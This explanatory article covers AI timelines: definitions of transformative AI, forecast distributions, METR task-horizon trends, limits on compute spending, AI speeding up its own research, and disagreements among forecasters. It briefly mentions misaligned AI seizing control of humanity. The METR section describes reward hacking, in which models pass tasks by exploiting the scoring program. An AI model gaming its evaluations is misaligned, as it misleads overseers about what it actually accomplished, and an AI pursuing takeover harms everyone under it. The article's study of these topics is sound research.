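# AI timelines and the choice between the next few years and the longer run

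## What are AI timelines, and which choices depend on them?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability. People who work on AI policy and safety mostly care about a level high enough to change civilisation, and their dates for it differ by decades. The disagreement matters because money, careers, research and laws all take time to have an effect. A plan that needs ten years is a poor one if AI transforms the world in three. Planning for the next three years is also risky, because the work may bring little lasting benefit if nothing decisive happens for thirty.

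Suppose a 22-year-old who wants to help governments handle advanced AI can start either a junior policy job or a five-year doctorate in January 2027. The job would let her do one unit of useful work a year. The doctorate would yield nothing until she finished it, then two units a year from 2032 on, because of what she had learned and whom she had met. Assume also that only work done before AI transforms the world counts. If that happens at the end of 2029, she would have done three units of work in the job and none with the doctorate. At the end of 2036, the two options would tie at ten units each. At the end of 2046, the job would have produced 20 units and the doctorate 30. These numbers are invented, but many real choices involve a similar trade-off, and she cannot rank her options without some view of how likely AI is to transform the world before the end of 2036.

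Cutting off the student's work at arrival is a simplification, but there is a reason for it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), plans around the point of civilisational change because events after it would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (2026), a newsletter post, objects to treating that point as a deadline because people will make some of the most important decisions about AI before it and some after it, and have probably made a few already. If so, the student loses less by finishing late than the cut-off implies.

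### Transformative AI and neighbouring terms

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. For example, it could double the rate of scientific progress. If it were misaligned, meaning that its goals were not the ones its makers intended, it could also carry out an AI takeover, which means gaining lasting control over humanity against humanity's will. Its arrival is early if it comes within about five years and late if it takes more than about ten.

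In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete tests. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, for about what human workers cost, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or account for over half of its wages. AI surveillance or weapons would qualify if they drove the transition themselves. He wanted the definition to include systems that lack many human abilities but still transform the world through a few fields.

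The term "transformative AI" has never been precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. One ambiguity directly affects timelines, because Karnofsky's short definition depends on what AI has brought about, while a definition based on capability can count transformative AI as having arrived years before the change shows in any economic statistic.

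Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks. There is no settled test for it, so *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities to help fill that gap. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already qualify as AGI. He would set a higher standard, but grants that the matter is open to debate.

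Superintelligence lies further out. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

Full automation of AI R&D means that AI systems do all the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems. It demands less breadth than AGI, since it requires no skill at teaching or law, and it could come first and speed up everything else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines two related thresholds by what an AI company would prefer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the "Automated Coder", a threshold reached when the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a higher threshold, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached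 when the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

### Why dates for different thresholds do not compare

Lifland and colleagues now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Academic AI researchers give an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts. Part of the fifteen-year gap is real disagreement, and part is due to the survey's age, since the researchers answered in December 2024. But one person could hold both views if she thought that AI would automate its own development first and that plumbing and surgery would take another fifteen years.

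An earlier round of the same survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked random groups drawn from 2,778 researchers one of two questions. The first was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116, even though an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so reaching the first should mean reaching the second, or nearly so.

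Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the first question, about tasks, told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second, about occupations, came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Those questions may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when they read "occupation", or may have predicted when automation would be adopted, although they were asked when it would be feasible. The gap remains in the latest round, where Portfolio gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

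Even for a single threshold, forecast dates depend on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, the 50% point was 17 years away. When they instead named the years and asked for the probabilities, it was 34 years away.

Labels also change meaning over time. In the survey that Karnofsky relied on in 2016, high-level machine intelligence meant AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a far lower bar than the newer survey's definition, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly pairs the older definition with the newer survey's result. If specialists can confuse the two, a reader who sees only a date in a headline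 is unlikely to know what it refers to.

### A timeline is a distribution

Nobody can confidently name the year transformative AI will arrive, so a timeline is best stated as a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible date. The table shows an invented distribution and the work the student would have done by each date, capped at twenty years.

| Arrival at the end of | Chance | Units of work from the job | Units of work from the doctorate |
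|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| 2029 | 20% | 3 | 0 |
| 2031 | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| 2033 | 10% | 7 | 4 |
| 2035 | 10% | 9 | 8 |
| 2040 | 10% | 14 | 18 |
| 2047 | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| 2058 | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| 2085 | 10% | 20 | 30 |

The mode, the single most likely date, is 2029. The median, the date with half the probability on either side of it, falls between 2033 and 2035, or about 2034. The 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2058, leaving out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning that most of the probability falls in the early years and the rest is spread over the decades after them.

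Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully say both that 2029 is the most likely year for transformative AI and that there is a 70% chance it won't have arrived by then. "Around 2034" is also a fair answer, though most listeners would take it to mean 2033 to 2035, and the forecast puts only a fifth of its probability there. Real forecasts have this shape too. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

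### Probability times leverage

If the student plans for the mode, the job produces three units and the doctorate none. If she plans for the median, the job produces eight and the doctorate six. But if she weights the output in every row by its probability and adds the results, the job comes to 10.3 units and the doctorate to 12.0. The doctorate produces at most five units less than the job in the early rows, and ten more in each of the last three. A plan based on a single date ignores the differences in the other rows.

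The sum she has just done is the basic rule for choosing under an uncertain timeline. The value of an action is the sum, over all arrival dates, of the probability of the date times the good the action does if that date is the true one:

value of action *a* = Σ P(*t*) × G(*a*, *t*)

P(*t*) is the probability that transformative AI arrives at date *t*, and G(*a*, *t*) is the good that action *a* does if it arrives then. So far the student has unrealistically treated every unit of work as equally useful whenever transformative AI arrives. Leverage is how much a given piece of work improves the outcome if transformative AI arrives at a given date, and it can vary greatly between dates. One reason is neglectedness, which is how little work others will do on a problem. An extra person adds more when fewer people are working on it.

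Suppose that a unit of work does three times as much good if AI arrives by 2031, because few others will have had time to prepare. The job's total rises to 12.9 while the doctorate's stays at 12.0, so the job ranks first again, as it does with any factor above about 2.3. Multiplier uses a factor of three for arrivals before 2029, relative to the eight years after, and states that its figures may be totally wrong. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), doubt that early dates should get this much extra weight in every case. So even if the student knew the exact probability of each arrival date, she might not know which option to choose, because the ranking also depends on this factor.

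Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow. LessWrong's glossary entry *AI Timelines* distinguishes the timeline, which concerns when AI reaches a milestone, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens afterwards. Takeoff speed still affects leverage, because a slow takeoff gives institutions warning and time to respond. A fast takeoff would be driven by AI that speeds up AI research. If each advance makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also notes how little agreement there is. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, gave 8%.

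### Choices that depend on the date, and choices that do not

AI timelines matter most for choices that take time, effort or money early and bring benefits late. Ord's examples are founding a research field, writing a book, completing a PhD and rising through a large organisation. Taylor and MacAskill add outreach to school pupils and support for candidates for state office, who need years to reach a more powerful one. Timelines also matter for plans that depend on present conditions. Investing in today's leading AI companies pays best if AI arrives before rivals overtake them or a slump cuts their value, and detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are also most useful if AI arrives early.

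The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most revisions to forecasts change nothing for anyone with a strong plan, and that a plan that depends on every small revision is probably too finicky to pursue. The first claim holds for any option that beats its rivals in every row of the table, because the probabilities then don't affect the choice. It also partly holds for the student, who can ignore monthly news about forecasts unless they change a lot. If every unit of work is again equally useful, she could move ten percentage points from 2085 to 2028 and the doctorate would still lead, by 9.0 to 8.5. If she moved another ten to 2028, this time from 2058, the job would lead by 6.7 to 6.0.

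### Two meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

The rule takes the good an action does as given. People disagree about that too, and the terms "near-term" and "long-term" obscure the disagreement because each has two meanings. "Near-term" can describe AI that will arrive soon or harms that people suffer now. "Long-term" can describe a distant arrival date or effects that outlast everyone alive. Academics dispute whether the two terms are useful. It is clearer to keep "early" and "late" for arrival dates and use other terms for what is at stake. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and loss of privacy. Long-run consequences are effects of advanced AI that last for generations, including extinction, lasting loss of human control and lasting concentration of power.

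When someone expects transformative AI to arrive doesn't determine how much they care about the long-term future. A trade-union lawyer may expect it by 2030 and care almost entirely about people alive today. She has reason to work on job loss and on preventing an AI takeover, because a takeover in 2030 would harm those same people. A historian of institutions may think 2070 is more likely and care mainly about the centuries after it, so she studies how concentrated power becomes permanent. She will find little to do about this year's models, although her concerns are as long-term as anyone's.

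People who agree about what is at stake can still focus on different periods. Taylor and MacAskill judge all work by its effect on the long-run future. They conclude that efforts to prevent takeover probably have the most leverage if full automation of AI R&D comes within two to ten years, and that efforts to improve a future without takeover probably have the most if it takes longer than ten. People can also care about enormous stakes without being confident that transformative AI will arrive soon. When Open Philanthropy made risks from advanced AI a major priority in 2016, Karnofsky claimed only that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He wrote that without that belief, the cause would probably have stayed on the list, but lower down.

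## How fast have AI capabilities grown, and can the growth continue?

AI systems have improved quickly since 2019, but it is hard to say how quickly, because most tests of AI stop being useful as the systems improve. Researchers usually measure progress with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Once AI systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes a good model from a better one. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody can draw a long trend through them. In reading comprehension, scores began to rise rapidly only after 2016, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a May 2025 blog post by Second Thoughts. By 2018 language models were beating humans on one reading comprehension test, though they were still useless for most tasks.

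### METR's task horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gets round this problem by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed experts on software and research tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% task horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

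In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table gives five of its results and two later ones. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | Confidence interval |
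|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours | at the edge of what the tasks can measure |

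The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's January figures give 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters. On METR's earlier, smaller task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and GPT-5's estimated time horizon was about a third lower.

The newest values are the least certain, because METR has few tasks hard enough that the newest models fail at them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the error bars: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March 2026, a year after METR first published results from the benchmark, his colleague Ajeya Cotra described it as nearly saturated. She still thought that progress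 had been faster than she expected. In January she had guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and seven weeks later that guess already looked much too low.

Scores also depend on how METR treats reward hacking, in which a model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR removed or rewrote some tasks partly because they made this easy. A model's measured horizon is longer if METR counts such passes as successes than if it counts them as failures.

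Horizons are much shorter when results must be reliable. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that it does, and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and part of the growth since GPT-4 came from that easier range.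 Growth above 30 minutes has not slowed much, though. The time horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added tasks far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

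### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

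Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% task horizon. By that rule, 16.4 points a year means a doubling every 111 days, and 14 points a year means one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. That match is partly to be expected, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

A faster rise on such measures may not mean that AI is improving faster at everything. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have focused on those fields, where computers can check answers automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so the shape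 of a trend line may come from the scale rather than from AI's progress.

### Extrapolating to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. An AI system with a horizon that long would have an even chance of completing a year-long project, which would bring full automation of AI R&D much closer. The projection below is simple arithmetic on the figures above, not a forecast by METR, and it assumes that the doubling time stays constant and is the same at both success rates. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings from 16 hours and about nine from 4 hours.

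| Doubling time | Basis | From 16 hours, at 50% success | From 4 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 4 months | Newsroom America's figure | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 3.7 years | 4.8 years |

Projected from early 2026, the 50% horizon reaches a working year between late 2027 and the end of 2029, depending on the trend line. The starting value can matter as much, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which take eleven months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest.

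None of this comes close to explaining why some people expect transformative AI before 2030 and others expect it after 2050. They must disagree about other things, chiefly whether long benchmark tasks represent real work and whether the growth can continue.

### Do benchmark tasks stand for real work?

METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all the tasks behind its original trend involve software engineering or research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these tasks are unrealistic even as software work and that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He cites METR's own list of differences from real tasks: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. Lee adds that in an ordinary workplace, it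 may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

AI companies' records of their own work offer a check on estimates based on benchmarks. Naam uses figures from Google and OpenAI on the tasks their staff give to AI agents, which are systems that work with little supervision. The agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

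A gap of a factor of 33 would delay the date by only about five doublings, which take 15 months at the fastest of METR's rates and 2.7 years at the slowest. Even starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach a working year after 13 doublings, or between three and seven years at those rates. The delay would reach decades only if the horizon also grew much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. At one doubling every two years, for example, 13 doublings would take 26 years.

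The evidence on that growth rate conflicts. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at those low success rates more than doubled in seven months. That is roughly METR's long-run pace or faster. The two findings could both be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved.

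Some kinds of work may not fit on the time-horizon scale. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, and it may be years before anyone knows whether the choice was right, so there is little data to train on. If this kind of judgement improves slowly, people could still be in charge of research even when AI has a very long time horizon on coding tasks.

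### What drives the growth, and why it may slow

AI companies have improved their models by using more computing power to train them, spending more money to buy it, and finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. The importance of each has varied over time. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses figures that OpenAI published on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5.2 was only slightly better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in between must therefore have come from later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that produced models able to reason at length. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. But OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve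 in these figures is an artefact.

Some of these gains may be hard to repeat. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's compute, the company could increase that amount many times over without buying many more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute.

The total depends on money, because more revenue pays for more compute. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold at the time of writing. Growth this fast cannot last. Starting from a round figure of $100 billion in 2026, revenue growing at even the slowest of those rates would pass $10 trillion in 2030 and $100 trillion in 2032, nearly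 as much as the whole world economy produces today. Investors can pay for compute before the revenue arrives, but at such rates they too would run out of money within a few years. So spending growth must slow sharply by around 2030, unless AI has already made the economy far larger, in which case it would already be transformative.

If rapid growth in compute is what makes transformative AI likely, the chance that it arrives in any given year is high now and will fall once the growth slows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance is 12% in each year from 2027, provided that it hasn't already arrived. If that rate never changed, the cumulative chance of arrival would reach 50% by mid-2032 and 75% by late 2037. If the rate instead dropped to 3% a year after 2030, the cumulative chance would reach 50% at the end of 2036 and 75% only in 2059. Someone can therefore think transformative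 AI quite likely before 2031 and still leave a quarter of the probability for the period after 2059.

### Could AI research make up for slower spending?

AI that does AI research could keep progress going after spending slows, because better algorithms would take the place of more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far that AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts that Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and gave METR eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later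 AI.)

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that Anthropic's earlier estimates were at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, and that the newest figure includes unreleased models. He also quotes Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold.

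The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and attributes about 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)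 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a company. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as each person in it. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey and found the report inadequately supported. Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research its model Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates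 from these ratings that Claude will lead the research by mid-2027, but the projection relies on the company's own ratings.

OpenAI's agents do a lot of work, but it is less clear how much that work achieves. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 they were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Over the previous six months, more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help at least once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute, so it is hard to say how much the agents contributed. Staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra told OpenAI that the key ideas still came mainly from people, iXBT reports.

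METR has also directly tested whether AI agents are worth their cost on a research problem, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR's uncertain estimate is that human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%. Agents gave better value than people up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. This suggests that agents are useful for cheap improvements but fall behind on harder ones. However, METR tested them on only one problem, which people had already optimised heavily, and newer models may do better.

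AI can speed up its own development without setting off a runaway process, so these results are more compatible than they seem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as feedback loops. The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%, and multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. The paper also allows for AI that improves on AI research benchmarks without improving at most economically valuable work.

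Suppose a single loop has a strength of 0.5. A 1% gain in capability from other sources then leads to a further 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Such a loop doubles the pace of progress, about as much as METR found at Anthropic, and then adds no further acceleration unless it strengthens. At a strength of 0.8 it would multiply the pace by five, and at 1 or more the gains would no longer shrink from one round to the next.

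The same calculation shows how far AI research could make up for slower spending. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. If gains from other sources later fell by half, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would keep progress at the pace of the years before October 2025. If they fell by nine-tenths, progress with the same loop would drop to a fifth of that pace, and restoring it would require a strength of 0.9.

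## When do forecasters expect transformative AI, and how should a plan use so wide a range?

Forecasters work from largely the same evidence about AI capabilities, yet their dates lie more than twenty years apart. The AI Futures Project expects its "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone in 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, gives a median date of 2050 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly.

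In *Broad Timelines* for Forethought, Toby Ord gives his own forecast and quotes one by the forecaster Ege Erdil. The Metaculus dates below come from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026. Metaculus pools its users' forecasts.

| Forecaster | Forecast from | Threshold | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
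| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | none stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | none stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | none stated |
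| Toby Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | none stated |
| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | science continues without major disruption |
| Ege Erdil | quoted in March 2026 | full automation of remote work | median 2045 | none stated |
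| LEAP | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

LEAP's forecast assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes it look earlier than it is. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the panel's median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, so the panel gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

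### Different thresholds or real disagreement?

AI Impacts' survey shows that changing the threshold can move the same group's forecast by decades. Metaculus users' forecasts for their two kinds of general AI are four years apart.

Thresholds cannot explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and LEAP, though. The AI Futures Project's higher threshold, AI that beats the very best experts at virtually every cognitive task, is harder to reach than LEAP's, yet the project gives it roughly even odds before 2028, more than twenty years ahead of the panel's date. LEAP's limit on cost might account for some of the difference, if the first such systems are very expensive. The panel also answered before METR published its findings about Anthropic. But by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was already mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*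 (2026), so most of the gap predates METR's report.

Forecasters disagree just as much when they answer nearly the same question. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median for that threshold was once 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, and Ord reports that it has moved earlier since 2023. Differences in wording can hardly explain this gap of about 18 years. Hassabis also combines a demanding threshold with an early date. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test for AGI, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

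People also disagree about how long it takes to get from one threshold to the next. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi expects that a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. Ord is less sure. He compares a new superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks the experience and trust that a senior job requires. He guesses that acquiring them could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Two people could therefore agree that AI will automate AI research in 2028 and still differ by a decade about when it will transform the world.

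Some forecasters are unsure of their own views. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more carefully, he found he was close to Lifland on both thresholds, with a shorter timeline to the Automated Coder and a longer one to AI that beats top experts.

### How the dates have moved

Researchers have predicted human-level machines almost since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected past predictions and found that over a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and that experts' dates looked much like non-experts'. This record is a good reason to distrust any forecast based on a general feeling that human-level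 AI is about two decades away.

Most forecasts have moved earlier over the past decade. Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI experts in 2016, and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credits them with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, observed that "short" and "long" timelines have changed meaning. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, and people with long ones saw no sign of it arriving in the next 30. Now many firm believers in "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. On Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell within five years from about 50 years to about 5.

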